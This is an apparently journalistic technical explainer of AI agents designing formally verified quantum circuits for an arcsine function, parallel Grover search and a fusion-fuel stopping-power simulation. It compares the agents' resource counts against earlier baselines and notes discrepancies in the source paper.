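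The arcsine is hardest to compute near 1 and −1, where its slope, 1/√(1 − y²), grows without limit. Between the largest input below 1 and 1 itself, the arcsine rises by about 2⁻¹¹, or 4,096 output steps. A single polynomial would need a high degree to approximate this curve. Methods that approach the answer by repeated shifts and additions avoid the polynomial but require long chains of reversible multiplications.

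### Kickmix circuits and what tests can show

The kickmix model comes from *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026), which used it to test circuits for attacking cryptography. It allows three kinds of operation:

- Reversible logic gates, such as X, the controlled-NOT, the Toffoli gate and the controlled swap, turn one bit string into another.
- The gates Z, CZ and CCZ multiply the state by −1 if their one, two or three qubits all hold 1.
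- Measurement erases ancillas by the method already described for the Toffoli gate.

The circuit uses the Hadamard gate only in erasures, where a measurement immediately follows it, so the state stays a single bit string with a sign. A simulator has to store only the sign and one bit per qubit, and its running time is proportional to the number of gates.

*Leveraging verifiable structure in quantum circuits to find more efficient compilations* (Khattar, Rubin and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulator that runs 64 to 512 inputs at once and simulates 6 × 10¹⁰ gates a second on one processor core. At that speed, simulating the 1,038 Toffoli gates in the agents' best kickmix circuit for all 16,777,217 inputs between −1 and 1 would take about 0.3 seconds. The Clifford gates would add to this, but a full check would still take only seconds.

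The simulator tracks the sign, so it catches sign errors as well as wrong output bits. It also catches erasures that lack the necessary sign correction. When the circuit erases a qubit by measuring it, the simulator picks the outcome at random and flips the sign if the outcome is 1 and the qubit held 1. If the circuit fails to correct this, about half the runs on that input end with the wrong sign, so a few repetitions expose the mistake. For this reason, Khattar and colleagues run each of 3,133,452 inputs 64 times in a benchmark for computing 1/√x.

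Testing every value of y still does not cover every case in the arcsine specification, because each y can be paired with 2²⁵ different values of b. Running the Toffoli gates alone on all 2⁵⁰ pairs would take one core about 225 days. A tester would normally use a random sample instead. Khattar and colleagues calculate that a circuit with a failure rate above about 88.7/N has at most a 2⁻¹²⁸ chance of passing N random tests. On that basis, 102,400 passes put the failure rate below 0.1 per cent. But if the circuit were wrong for a single value of y between −1 and 1, a sample of that size would miss the error more than 99 per cent of the time.

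They also derive that, for superpositions, a failure rate of ε changes the probability of any later measurement result by at most 2√ε, which is about 0.06 for a failure rate of 0.1 per cent. This bound holds only if the tests draw each input with the probability it has in the superposition, so it would not cover an algorithm that put most of its amplitude on the faulty inputs. The Lean theorem has no such condition, because it covers every superposition of y and b.

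### Three stages of search

Shirobokov and colleagues first had the agents search among kickmix circuits, using tests as feedback, and the agents found one with 102 qubits and 4,884 T gates, a spacetime cost of 498,168. The agents then moved to the Lean specification, starting from the algorithm they had found. At first they used only gates that kickmix could express, and reached 100 qubits and 4,152 T gates, a spacetime cost of 415,200. They then used gates outside the kickmix set and reduced the T gates to 3,698, still with 100 qubits, for a spacetime cost of 369,800.

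This account comes from the paper's appendix, which places the step from 498,168 to 415,200 after the move to Lean. The main text combines the first two stages and credits the kickmix search with the whole reduction to 415,200. The discrepancy affects how much of the reduction can be attributed to each method.

### How the circuit works

The arcsine is an odd function, so arcsin(−y) = −arcsin(y). The circuit therefore works with |y| and flips the output register according to the sign of y. It also splits the answer into |y| and a remainder, arcsin|y| − |y|, which is small for most inputs. At |y| = 0.5, for instance, the arcsine is about 0.5236, so the remainder is about 0.0236.

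To approximate the remainder, the circuit divides the range from 0 to 1 into 440 intervals and uses a separate quadratic, A + Bt + Ct², on each, where t is the position within the interval. The width of an interval is roughly proportional to its distance from 1, d = 1 − |y|. Near 1, the arcsine is about π/2 − √(2d). The error of a quadratic fit is roughly proportional to the cube of the interval's width times the function's third derivative, which for √d is proportional to d^(−5/2). The error is therefore roughly proportional to d³ · d^(−5/2) = √d, so the fit improves towards 1 even though the curve gets steeper. The circuit treats |y| = 1 as a special case, and the next closest input is 2⁻²³ away, so a finite number of intervals is enough.

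For each input, the circuit goes through these steps:

1. It counts the leading zeros of 1 − |y|, which shows roughly how many times the distance to 1 has halved, and uses controlled swaps to shift the bits left accordingly. This gives the interval's number s, which has nine bits, and the offset t.
2. A lookup block computes the coefficients A, B and C from s.
3. Squaring and addition circuits add A + Bt + Ct² to the output.
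4. Measurements erase the coefficients and other temporary values without T gates. The circuit then reverses the shift and the sign conversion, which restores y and cleans the remaining ancillas.

Steps 2 to 4 overlap to save qubits. The input and output take 50 of the 100 qubits, so everything else has to fit into 50 ancillas. The circuit first looks up the 19 high bits of A, adds them to the output and erases them. It then reuses those qubits for t² and further coefficient bits.

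The interval number needs only two ancillas for its nine bits. Six are already present as the top six bits of t. A seventh replaces a bit of |y| that the circuit can later recompute from s. An eighth has its own ancilla, and the last replaces the top bit of the input register, whose value moves to the second ancilla. At its fullest, the workspace holds 19 bits of A, 24 bits of B and C, five qubits for the lookup and these two ancillas.

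### Looking up the coefficients

Each coefficient bit is a fixed function of the nine bits of s. A designer could write this function as a table with one entry per interval, and any such table equals an XOR of products of the input bits. For example, a table for two bits with the entries 0, 1, 1, 1 equals s₁ ⊕ s₂ ⊕ s₁s₂. A coefficient bit in the arcsine circuit could be, for example, s₁s₄ ⊕ s₂s₃s₇ ⊕ s₅.

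Adding a single bit such as s₅ to the coefficient uses no T gates, because a controlled-NOT can do it. Products need AND gates, which use four T gates each. The kickmix version first builds a few products that many coefficient bits share. It then forms each coefficient bit by adding in the products that bit needs, using one AND gate per product.

The final circuit replaces most of these AND gates with blocks that use interference. A block computes an XOR of several products at once, such as pq ⊕ uv, where p, q, u and v are bits derived from s. It begins with a Hadamard gate, which puts the coefficient qubit into an equal superposition of |0⟩ and |1⟩. T gates and their inverses then change the relative phase of the two branches. A second Hadamard gate converts a relative phase of zero to 0 and a relative phase of half a turn to 1.

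Controlled-NOTs can make the phase depend on the input by adding L, an XOR of input bits, to the coefficient qubit before a T gate and removing it afterwards. If L = 0, the T gate advances the phase of the |1⟩ branch by an eighth of a turn. If L = 1, it advances the |0⟩ branch instead, which changes the relative phase by an eighth of a turn in the opposite direction. An inverse T gate has the reverse effect in both cases.

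Six such gates are enough for pq ⊕ uv. One possible set has T gates with L equal to 0, p, q and p ⊕ q ⊕ u ⊕ v, and inverse T gates with L equal to p ⊕ q ⊕ u and p ⊕ q ⊕ v. If all four bits are 0, the T gates contribute four eighths of a turn and the inverse gates subtract two, leaving two eighths. If p = q = 1 and u = v = 0, the total is minus two eighths. In general, the total is equivalent to two eighths when pq ⊕ uv = 0 and to minus two eighths when it is 1. A Clifford gate shifts these totals to zero and half a turn, respectively, before the second Hadamard gate.

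A block for r pairs of bits uses 2r + 2 T gates, while separate AND gates would use 4r, so the block needs close to half as many when r is large. Each block also leaves a sign that depends on s, which the circuit cancels with Clifford gates.

The circuit has 41 of these blocks, each covering between two and seven pairs. Together they use 594 T gates, which by the formula means they cover 256 pairs. Separate ANDs for those pairs would need 1,024 T gates, 430 more. The blocks also need no scratch qubits of their own, so the circuit can postpone more of B and C until it has added and cleared the high bits of A, leaving qubits free for the addition. The T-gate count for the whole lookup-and-add stage falls by 454, from 1,348 to 894. In the finished circuit, 3,104 T gates come from the 776 AND gates and the other 594 from the blocks.

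Kickmix cannot express a block because the coefficient qubit is in two states at once while the T gates act. Shirobokov and colleagues conclude that the circuit would be hard to test on an ordinary computer, but that may be too strong for this design. When the input is a bit string, a block creates only two branches and then merges them back into one bit string. If the blocks run one after another, a simulator that follows two branches could test the circuit, although the existing kickmix simulator could not.

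### Testing the factor of 290

The baseline is the 2018 circuit by Häner and colleagues. It uses a polynomial for inputs between −0.5 and 0.5. For larger x it relies on the identity

arcsin x = π/2 − 2 arcsin √((1 − x)/2),

which brings the argument back into that range at the price of a square root. To find √z, the circuit computes 1/√z by Newton's method and multiplies by z. Each Newton iteration replaces an estimate g with g(1.5 − zg²/2), after a cheap first guess adapted from the video game Quake III Arena.

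Shirobokov and colleagues take the version with 35-bit numbers, three Newton iterations and polynomials of degree 3. They count 34,608 Toffoli gates for the polynomial and 75,536 for the square root, including the gates that reverse each calculation. The total is 110,144 Toffoli gates, or 440,576 T gates. Multiplying the number of T gates by the 245 qubits of the square-root part gives a spacetime cost of 1.08 × 10⁸, about 292 times that of the final circuit.

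They call this a lower bound because the 2018 circuit has a maximum error of about 10⁻⁶, eight times what the specification allows, and greater accuracy would raise the count. The count also leaves out registers that must persist throughout and the steps that combine the two parts. They found that a 2024 circuit based on CORDIC, a shift-and-add method, was not a closer competitor. When they ran its code on this type of input, the maximum error was 9 × 10⁻³.

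The polynomial count, however, doesn't match its source. It is twice 17,304, which the table by Häner and colleagues lists for exp(−x) with degree 3 and an error of 10⁻⁷. The arcsine entry with the same degree and error is 7,784. Their formula for the complete arcsine, including the combining steps, gives 91,240 Toffoli gates for this version, which is below the supposed lower bound and reduces the ratio to about 242. But the circuit has to keep both x and the polynomial's result while it computes the square root. Two more 35-qubit registers would raise the ratio to about 311, so the missing qubits could offset the excess gates.

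A more important objection is that the baseline is old. Shirobokov and colleagues point out in a footnote that a newer circuit for 1/√x, by Khattar and colleagues, needs only 7,735 Toffoli gates and 260 qubits. They estimate that it could reduce the resources the baseline needs by a factor of up to three, which would lower the ratio to about 100. Combining this circuit with the arcsine entry for the polynomial gives a ratio of roughly 77. This assumes that the newer circuit, which takes a 22-bit input and writes its answer as a phase, could be adapted with little overhead.

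| Version of the baseline | Toffoli gates | Qubits | Cost relative to the final circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count by Shirobokov and colleagues | 110,144 | 245 | 292 |
| Complete formula by Häner and colleagues | 91,240 | 245 | 242 |
| Same formula with two more registers | 91,240 | 315 | 311 |
| Newer 1/√x circuit and arcsine polynomial entry | 27,491 | 260 | 77 |

Other parts of the 2018 design are also out of date. Its multiplications consist of controlled additions, which take 3n + 3 Toffoli gates for n-bit numbers, or 12n + 12 T gates at four T gates per Toffoli. *Halving the cost of quantum addition*, Craig Gidney's paper from the same year, gives a controlled adder with about 8n T gates. *Optimised T counts and active volume estimates* (2025) modifies the piecewise-polynomial part. Rebuilding the 2018 circuit with current methods would therefore close some of the gap without a new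 algorithm. The agents' circuit would probably still use tens of times fewer T gates, and it is more accurate than the version in the baseline.

Most of the improvement came from the tested search, whichever baseline is right. The kickmix stage alone reduced the published figure of 1.08 × 10⁸ by a factor of about 217. The work after the move to Lean contributed a further factor of 1.35, which does not depend on the baseline. Of that, a factor of 1.20 came from circuits that kickmix could still express, so a longer tested search might have found them too. The remaining factor of 1.12 required gates outside the kickmix set.

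## Parallel quantum search

The arcsine theorem covers a single circuit with 25-bit registers. In the search problem, the agents had to write programs that work on lists of any length and prove how the programs' resource use grows with the length.

The list has N items, of which k are targets, and nothing about its order helps to find them. When there is one target, an ordinary program checks about N/2 items on average. In 1996 Lov Grover published a quantum algorithm that needs about (π/4)√N checks. For a list of 2²⁰ items, a little over a million, Grover's algorithm needs about 804 checks, compared with about 524,000 for the ordinary program.

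### Grover's algorithm

Each check is a query to the oracle. The oracle acts on an index x and a marker qubit b:

|b⟩|x⟩ → |b ⊕ f(x)⟩|x⟩,

where f(x) is 1 if item x is a target and 0 if not. If the marker starts in (|0⟩ − |1⟩)/√2, flipping it only multiplies the state by −1. The query then changes the sign of every target's amplitude and leaves the marker as it was.

The algorithm starts with an equal superposition of all N indices. Measuring this state would give a target with probability k/N = sin²θ, where θ is a small angle. Each round makes one query and then reflects the state about the starting superposition, which takes no query. The query's sign change is also a reflection, so together they rotate the state by 2θ. After j rounds the angle is (2j + 1)θ, so the probability of measuring a target is sin²((2j + 1)θ).

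With four items and one target, θ is 30°, so a single round brings the state to 90° and the measurement is certain to give the target. In a long list, θ is close to √(k/N) radians, and reaching 90° takes about (π/4)√(N/k) rounds. Further rounds carry the state past 90°, and the probability of success falls.

### Several queries per round

Each of the agents' programs may make up to m queries per round, on m registers. The registers belong to one quantum computer, so a program can entangle them. The program receives k in advance, must stop with probability 1 and may return only correct answers, so it cannot save queries by accepting a small risk of error. Its efficiency is measured by the expected number of rounds.

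The program returns one target in the find-any task and all k targets in the find-all task. A find-all program needs no query to unmark a target it has found, because it already has the target's index and can use it to flip the marker back.

To find a single target in a list of N items with m queries per round, Christof Zalka proposed in 1999 splitting the list into m blocks of N/m items and searching them in parallel. This takes about (π/4)√(N/m) rounds, so making 100 queries per round instead of one reduces the number of rounds by a factor of only 10.

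Shirobokov and colleagues express the cost of each program as a multiple of a fixed reference scale:

- for find-any, (π/4)√(N/(mk));
- for find-all, (π/4)√(N/m) · (1 + 1/√2 + … + 1/√k), which is the sum of the find-any scales with k, k − 1, … and finally 1 target left.

The scales are not lower limits, and good programs go below them. They also cancel out when one program's cost is divided by another's.

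Both m and k range over the powers of 2 from 1 to 1,024, which makes 121 pairs. For each pair and each task, the Lean theorem gives a fraction R such that the expected number of rounds is at most R times the reference scale for all sufficiently large N. The expected number is an average over all possible sets of k targets. It is also the worst case, because a program can shuffle the indices at random without adding rounds, which makes every set equally hard.

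No finite number of tests could establish such a theorem. Suppose a program needed 0.8√N + N/10⁹ rounds. At N = 2³⁰, the second term would add only about one round to 26,000, too few to notice. But the two terms are equal at N ≈ 6 × 10¹⁷, and for much longer lists the number of rounds would grow in proportion to N. Tests could not refute the theorem either, since a program that exceeds the bound at N = 2³⁰ may still meet it for every longer list. A proof avoids both problems by bounding each term for a general N. But the theorem does not specify how large N must be for the bound to hold, so it guarantees nothing about a list of a million items.

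### Two ways to beat the standard run

A standard Grover run rotates the state to about 90°. At 80° the probability of success is already 97 per cent, so the final ninth of the rounds adds only three percentage points. In 1998 Boyer, Brassard, Høyer and Tapp suggested stopping earlier and starting again if the measurement fails.

The best stopping point follows from a short calculation. Reaching an angle φ takes about (φ/2)√(N/k) rounds, and a run succeeds with probability sin²φ, so the program needs 1/sin²φ runs on average. The expected number of rounds, divided by the standard (π/4)√(N/k), is

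2φ/(π sin²φ).

This is smallest where tan φ = 2φ, at φ ≈ 1.166 radians (about 67°). Each run then succeeds with probability 0.845, and the constant is 0.879. Checking whether the measured item is a target takes one more query per run, which becomes negligible as the list grows.

A failed run still loses all its progress. Fang and Heunen (2026) avoid this in *Weakly Measured Loops for Quantum Amplitude Amplification* by measuring so weakly that a failure barely disturbs the state. In the oracle model, the program prepares the marker mostly in (|0⟩ − |1⟩)/√2, with a small component of (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2. A query changes the marker slightly if the input is a target and otherwise leaves it unchanged. The program then measures whether the marker is still in its starting state, which detects a change with some small probability κ for a target and never for a non-target.

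If the measurement detects a change, only targets remain in the superposition and the search ends. If it does not, the targets' amplitude shrinks by a factor of √(1 − κ) and changes sign, as in an ordinary Grover round. One query therefore serves as both the check and half of the next rotation.

The best place for these checks is 45°, where one Grover rotation raises the probability of success the most. The program gets there in π/(8θ) rounds, half the standard number. From then on, each failed check turns the state back by about κ/4 radians. Choosing κ = 8θ makes this 2θ, which the next rotation exactly restores. At 45° half of the probability is on targets, so each check succeeds with probability κ/2 = 4θ, and the loop runs for 1/(4θ) rounds on average. Dividing the total by the standard π/(4θ) gives

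(π/8 + 1/4)/(π/4) = 1/2 + 1/π ≈ 0.818.

| Strategy | Constant | Approximate expected rounds, one target in 2²⁰ items |
|---|---|---|
| Standard Grover run | 1 | 804 |
| Stopping early and restarting | 0.879 | 707 |
| Weakly measured loop | 0.818 | 658 |

The saving is an average. As the list grows, the probability that the loop runs longer than a standard run approaches e^(−π/2), or about 21 per cent. The saving also depends on knowing k, the number of targets. With no information about k, Fang and Heunen's method needs about 1.28 times as many queries as a standard run with k known.

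They show that no other checking angle gives a lower constant within the family of loops they consider. Some other kind of program might, but the agents did not find one. The agents' circuits only match the weakly measured loop for find-any with one query per round, and for either task with a single target. For one target and several queries, Shirobokov and colleagues themselves combined the loop with Zalka's blocks to make the comparison stricter.

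### Finding any target

Splitting the list into blocks works less well with several targets, because the speed of each search's rotation depends on the number of targets in its block, which is unknown. An alternative, which Gingrich, Williams and Cerf studied in 2000, is to run m independent searches of the whole list, stop them all early and restart if none has succeeded.

When m is large, the best time to stop is at a small angle x/√m. The probability that all m searches fail is then about e^(−x²), and the cost relative to the reference scale is

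(2/π) · x/(1 − e^(−x²)).

The minimum is 0.998, at x ≈ 1.12. Independent searches therefore lose almost everything that early stopping gains on a single register.

The agents' circuits instead treat the m registers as one search. The state is a superposition of tuples of m indices, one per register. In one round, gates on the marker qubits before and after the query combine the m answers into a single marker, which flips if an odd number of the registers hold a target. In a long list, a random choice of m indices contains a target with probability close to mk/N, and the chance of two or more targets is negligible by comparison. The combined search therefore behaves like an ordinary Grover search in which a fraction mk/N of the items are targets. It has a single rotation angle, which the program can calculate, and a single marker for the weak measurement. After success, one more round shows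 which register holds the target.

With this odd-parity reflection, the constant 1/2 + 1/π ≈ 0.818 also holds for every pair with at least two targets and two queries per round. The certified fractions must be slightly higher because this constant is irrational. This gives 100 improvements and 21 ties. The largest gain that Shirobokov and colleagues report for find-any is 0.998/0.818, or 1.22.

### Finding all targets

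The gains are larger for find-all, partly because the earlier work was less developed. In *Quantum search for multiple items using parallel queries*, Grover and Radhakrishnan proved in 2004 that the number of rounds must grow at least as fast as √(Nk/(m·min(m, k))). They also gave a simple algorithm that comes within a factor of order log m of this limit, but did not work out its constants. Shirobokov and colleagues turned it into a concrete schedule with two passes through the list, optimised where the first pass starts, and used the result as their baseline for several queries and several targets.

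Some of the agents' programs combine published methods using ordinary branches and loops. For example, when there are at least about as many targets as queries, each register can run its own weakly measured loop over the whole list. When a register finds a target, the program unmarks that target and restarts only that register, so the others keep their progress. Another program first searches the list in blocks. Any target it misses is probably in the same block as one it found, so the program searches only the blocks where it found targets again, dividing them among all m registers.

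The baselines do not include such combinations, although a human designer could have made them. With one query per round, the baseline for find-all repeats the early-stopped search and unmarks each target in turn. Replacing that search with the weakly measured loop alone would give a gain of 0.879/0.818, or about 1.07.

Other programs change what happens within a search. When targets are few compared with queries, one program searches all the blocks simultaneously and makes a weak measurement of whether every remaining target has been found. If the result is positive, it returns all of those targets at once; otherwise, all the searches continue. When targets far outnumber queries, another program repeatedly moves amplitude from targets in a query register into storage registers, without using any queries for the transfer.

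The largest gains come from a quantum walk over sets of m candidates. The walk takes place on a Johnson graph. *Quantum Query Complexity of Maximum Degree and its Generalizations* (2026) defines the graph's vertices as all subsets of a given size. Two sets are neighbours if they differ in one element. *Derandomization of quantum algorithm for triangle finding* (2023) describes how a search on this graph resembles Grover's algorithm. One operation acts as a reflection about the marked sets, and a series of walk steps acts as a reflection about the starting state.

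Such walks usually store the oracle's answers for the current set and use queries to update them when an element changes. A program with m queries per round can check a whole set of m candidates at once, so it doesn't need to store the answers, and moving between sets takes no queries.

In a simplified version of the walk, each round flips the sign of a set's amplitude once for every target in the set, then mixes neighbouring sets with an operation that uses no queries. If there is only one target, a random set contains it with probability m/N, and the walk reduces to a Grover search that takes (π/4)√(N/m) rounds. With more targets, the amplitude moves from sets with no targets to sets with one, then two, and so on.

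For two targets and two queries per round, this calculation only has to track whether a set contains no targets, one target or both. In a long list, the set contains both targets with probability 8/9 and neither with probability 1/9 after about 0.64√N rounds. If the search restarts after each failure, the expected number of rounds is 0.72√N. Finding the two targets one after the other with the odd-parity method would take 0.78√N rounds, and the reference scale is 0.95√N.

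A walk also avoids a weakness of searching in blocks. If 1,024 targets fall at random into 1,024 blocks, about 63 per cent of them share a block with another target, and measuring one block's index register can return only one of them. A set of candidates in a walk can contain any combination of targets.

Shirobokov and colleagues report gains of up to 2.57 times for find-all, compared with 1.41 in the first version of their paper. Their programs improve on the baseline for all 110 pairs with at least two targets and match it for the 11 pairs with one target. All these gains are constant factors. Grover and Radhakrishnan's limit rules out any program whose number of rounds grows more slowly than √N.

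### What the count leaves out

Only queries count toward the certified total, so the reflection over all m registers, the bookkeeping for found targets and the mixing of neighbouring sets in the walk add nothing to it, however many gates they need. A program may also use any number of qubits.

According to Shirobokov and colleagues, the number of qubits grows only in proportion to (m + k)·log₂N, and the number of gates per step is polynomial in m, k and log₂N. Both numbers can still be large when m and k are 1,024, and the cost theorem bounds only the number of rounds. For a list of 2²⁰ items, the query registers and their markers alone take 1,024 × 21 = 21,504 qubits, more than three times as many as the whole circuit for the light-sensitive molecule.

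Counting only queries makes sense when each query involves a long calculation, such as testing a candidate encryption key, because the oracle then uses most of the gates. When the oracle needs few gates, the other operations can determine which program is faster. The find-any circuits reduce the number of rounds by at most a factor of 1.22, so they would lose their whole advantage if the gates that link the registers made each round take 22 per cent longer than a round of independent searches.

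## Stopping power in fusion fuel

The other three problems are simulations of matter, where every T gate is counted. The first is to simulate an alpha particle slowing down in hydrogen.

In inertial-confinement fusion, lasers or another driver crush a pellet of deuterium and tritium until the nuclei fuse. Each fusion releases an alpha particle (a helium nucleus) with an energy of 3.5 MeV. The fuel ignites only if these particles heat it faster than it loses energy. Whether they do depends on the fuel's stopping power, the rate at which it absorbs the kinetic energy of a charged particle passing through. According to *Experimental discrimination of ion stopping models near the Bragg peak*, measurements in plasmas are scarce and mostly at high speeds, where theory agrees with the data. The theories are least certain near the Bragg peak, the speed at which the stopping force is greatest. The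 paper's measurements ruled out several standard models.

Calculating the stopping power is also hard, because the particle drives hundreds of electrons far from equilibrium. Ordinary computers can only approximate systems of this size, for example by having each electron respond to an average of the others. Shirobokov and colleagues note that no classical method is both efficient and systematically improvable. *Quantum computation of stopping power for inertial fusion target design* (2023), by Nicholas Rubin and colleagues, proposed a quantum calculation instead. The Google specification follows the model in this paper, which appeared in a journal in 2024.

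The model is a cube of hydrogen about 0.7 nanometres wide, at a density of 1 gram per cubic centimetre. It contains 218 electrons, 216 protons and the alpha particle, whose charge of +2 makes the cube neutral. A particle that leaves through one face re-enters through the opposite one. The alpha particle starts with an energy of about 1.6 MeV, at about two-thirds of the speed it has when fusion creates it. The longest run covers 10 atomic units of time, or 0.24 femtoseconds, in which the alpha particle crosses the cube about three times. The protons stay fixed, so only their charge matters, and deuterium or tritium nuclei in the same positions would give the same circuit.

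The alpha particle is part of the quantum state. Treating it as a moving classical charge would make the forces on the electrons change with time, and such forces take extra work to simulate.

Each run ends with a measurement of the alpha particle's momentum, whose result is random. The protocol therefore uses 50 runs at each of ten times, averages the kinetic energy at each time and obtains the stopping power from the slope of these averages. The starting state of the electrons also varies between runs to represent the temperature of the fuel.

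### From an energy operator to a circuit

The Hamiltonian H, or energy operator, is a matrix that describes the motion of all the particles and the forces between them. After a time t, a state |ψ⟩ becomes e^(−iHt)|ψ⟩. If the state has a definite energy E, this only multiplies it by the phase e^(−iEt). Any other state is a superposition of states with different energies, whose phases change at different rates, and this produces motion.

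A circuit cannot apply H directly, because H is usually not unitary. But a designer can write it as a weighted sum of unitary maps,

H = α₁U₁ + α₂U₂ + …,

with positive weights. The sum of the weights is λ. For example, take H = 3Z + 4X on one qubit, where Z multiplies |1⟩ by −1 and X swaps |0⟩ and |1⟩. This H has energies of 5 and −5, and λ = 7.

One ancilla is enough to build the sum:

1. Prepare the ancilla in √(3/7)|0⟩ + √(4/7)|1⟩.
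2. Apply Z to the qubit if the ancilla is 0, and X if it is 1.
3. Reverse the preparation.

The part of the output with the ancilla back in |0⟩ is H/λ = (3Z + 4X)/7 applied to the input. The whole circuit preserves the length of the state, so H/λ can never lengthen the input. So λ must be at least the largest absolute value of the energy of any state the qubits can hold.

A walk step consists of these operations followed by a sign change on every part of the state whose ancilla is not |0⟩. If each unitary in the sum is its own inverse, as Z and X are, the walk step acts on a state of energy E as a rotation by an angle θ, where

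cos θ = E/λ.

In the example, an energy of 5 gives an angle of about 44° and an energy of −5 gives about 136°. Repeating the step n times gives a rotation by nθ.

The simulation needs a different phase, e^(−iEt), which equals e^(−iλt cos θ). Quantum signal processing produces it from repeated walk steps. The circuit rotates one extra qubit between the steps, by angles that the designer works out in advance on an ordinary computer. These rotations determine how contributions from different numbers of steps combine. The right combination comes from the identity

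e^(−iλt cos θ) = Σₙ (−i)ⁿ Jₙ(λt) e^(inθ),

where n runs over all positive and negative whole numbers and the coefficients Jₙ are Bessel functions. Once n is somewhat larger than λt, the coefficients become tiny, so the circuit can stop there. For an allowed error ε, the number of walk steps is about

λt + (3^(2/3)/2) · (λt)^(1/3) · (log₂(1/ε))^(2/3).

For the design by Rubin and colleagues, λ is about 1.74 million hartrees, where a hartree is the atomic unit of energy, 27.2 electronvolts. Simulating one atomic unit of time therefore takes about 1.74 million walk steps. The second term adds only about 440 steps for an error of 0.01 and about 700 for an error of 0.0001, so greater accuracy requires few extra steps. The total amount of computation is close to λt times the amount for one step, and a designer can reduce it by lowering λ or by making each step require less computation.

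### What the specification requires

The specification fixes H and how the registers store the particles. Each electron's three momentum components take six qubits each, and the alpha particle's three take eight each, for a total of 3,948 qubits across all particles. The alpha particle's register stores only the difference between its momentum and its initial average momentum, because storing the full momentum would take many more qubits.

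The agents had to supply a circuit, and a unitary map W that the circuit carries out, such that

‖W|ψ⟩|0…0⟩ − e^(iφ)(e^(−iHt)|ψ⟩)|0…0⟩‖ ≤ 0.01.

The bars denote the length of the difference between the actual and ideal outputs. An error of 0.01 changes the probability of any later measurement result by at most one percentage point. The overall phase φ can take any value.

This inequality must hold for every arrangement of the 216 protons, including those between grid points, so the agents had to supply a construction that takes the positions as parameters and a resource bound that covers every arrangement. The same construction must handle every allowed initial momentum of the alpha particle, every division of the electrons into spin-up and spin-down, and each whole number of atomic time units from 1 to 10.

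The ideal output has all its ancillas in |0⟩, so anything left in them counts towards the error. They must also start in |0⟩ in every run, so the gate count includes preparing any other state the circuit needs. The agents' circuit prepares one such state in each run, a 48-qubit "phase gradient" that turns additions into phase changes. Initialization, done once per run, uses 59,600 T gates, which is negligible beside the roughly 10¹¹ in the walk steps. As elsewhere in the library, these counts are for the branch that uses the most gates.

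The remaining condition is that the specification requires accuracy only when the input |ψ⟩ is antisymmetric, meaning that exchanging any two electrons of the same spin multiplies the state by −1. Electrons of the same spin are indistinguishable, and their joint state always has this property. The specification for the light-sensitive molecule, by contrast, covers every state of the registers.

Testing the circuit on individual bit strings would use inputs that are not permitted, because the electrons' state must be antisymmetric. With 109 electrons of each spin, the simplest antisymmetric state is a superposition of (109!)² strings, or about 10³⁵², one for each way of assigning the electrons to the registers. The circuit can be wrong on individual strings and still be right on the superposition, because the errors cancel.

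### How the exclusion principle lowers λ

More than 90 per cent of λ in the earlier design comes from the forces between electrons and protons and between pairs of electrons. Each of the 47,088 electron–proton pairs and 23,653 electron pairs adds 22.53 hartrees, for a total of about 1.59 million of the 1.74 million hartrees.

Much of this is needed only because λ has to cover every state that the registers can hold, including impossible ones such as all 218 electrons in the same place. Antisymmetry rules that out. If two electrons of the same spin are at the same grid point, exchanging them leaves the arrangement unchanged, but it must also multiply the amplitude by −1. The amplitude therefore equals its own negative, so it is 0. This is the Pauli exclusion principle. Since there are only two spins, a point can hold at most two electrons. The agents' Lean proof establishes this limit for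 every state that the specification allows.

The circuit uses the limit when it applies the force at short range. Take a grid point near a proton, where each electron has an energy of −v. If n electrons are there, their energy is −vn. The usual sum has a separate term for each electron that might be there, and all these terms add to λ. The agents' subroutine instead checks every electron against the point in two branches of a superposition. Each electron it finds there multiplies one branch by i and the other by −i. The average of the branches is

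(iⁿ + (−i)ⁿ)/2 = cos(πn/2).

| Electrons at the point, n | Value needed, 1 − n | Value produced, cos(πn/2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | −1 | −1 |
| 3 | −2 | 0 |
| 4 | −3 | 1 |

For up to two electrons, multiplying the cosine by v gives v − vn, which is the correct energy plus a constant that changes only the overall phase φ. Since the cosine lies between −1 and 1, the point adds only v to λ, however many electrons the registers could place there.

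The circuit applies the wrong force when three or more electrons are at the same point, but this doesn't violate the theorem, because an antisymmetric state has no amplitude on such arrangements. The state also can't evolve into them during the run. Swapping electrons of the same spin leaves the true energy operator unchanged, so the operator keeps antisymmetric states antisymmetric. On these states, the circuit's simplified operator differs from the true one only by a constant, so the two continue to agree up to that constant however many times they are applied.

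This restriction means that the step preparing the initial state must produce an antisymmetric state, but a small deviation adds little error. If the state has a component of amplitude b that is not antisymmetric, simulating that component wrongly adds at most 2b to the error, because the distance between two unit vectors is at most 2. An amplitude of 0.001 would therefore add at most 0.002.

### The real-space grid and the stored momentum

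The cosine method counts electrons at a position, but the registers store momenta, so the circuit applies a quantum Fourier transform to all the electrons in every walk step. This turns amplitudes for momenta into amplitudes for positions on a grid, where the energy of a pair depends only on the distance between the particles. After applying the forces on the electrons, the circuit transforms the electrons back to momenta. Kinetic energy is easier to apply to momenta, so the kinetic terms stay in momentum form, as does the force between the alpha particle and the protons.

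Switching between positions and momenta was not new, since Rubin and colleagues had also considered product formulas, which alternate short periods of motion and interaction, with a Fourier transform in between. Within a walk step, the change of basis halves each pair's contribution to λ, to 11.3 hartrees, but this alone brings no benefit because the computation per step rises by about the same factor. The gain comes from combining the change of basis with the exclusion principle.

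Checking every electron against a grid point is worthwhile only where the force is strong. When a pair is more than about 0.6 Bohr radii (0.03 nanometres) apart, its energy is below 1.4 hartrees and the subroutine would take more computation than it saved. The circuit therefore splits the potential at 1.4 hartrees, using the cosine method for the short-range part and summing the long-range part over all pairs in the ordinary way. In the long-range part, each pair adds only 0.74 hartrees to λ, about a thirtieth of its contribution in the earlier design, and all 70,741 pairs together add about 52,000 hartrees.

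In the final circuit, λ is 135,600 hartrees. The other terms alone contributed about 150,000 in the earlier design, so the agents' circuit must also encode those terms more efficiently.

The protons caused a separate problem because they can lie between grid points. The circuit shifts all the electrons so that a proton falls on a grid point, applies the force from that proton, and then shifts the electrons back. Shifting an electron of momentum k by a distance R multiplies the amplitude by a phase that depends on k·R. Shifting all the electrons by the same distance multiplies these phases together, and the product depends only on their total momentum P.

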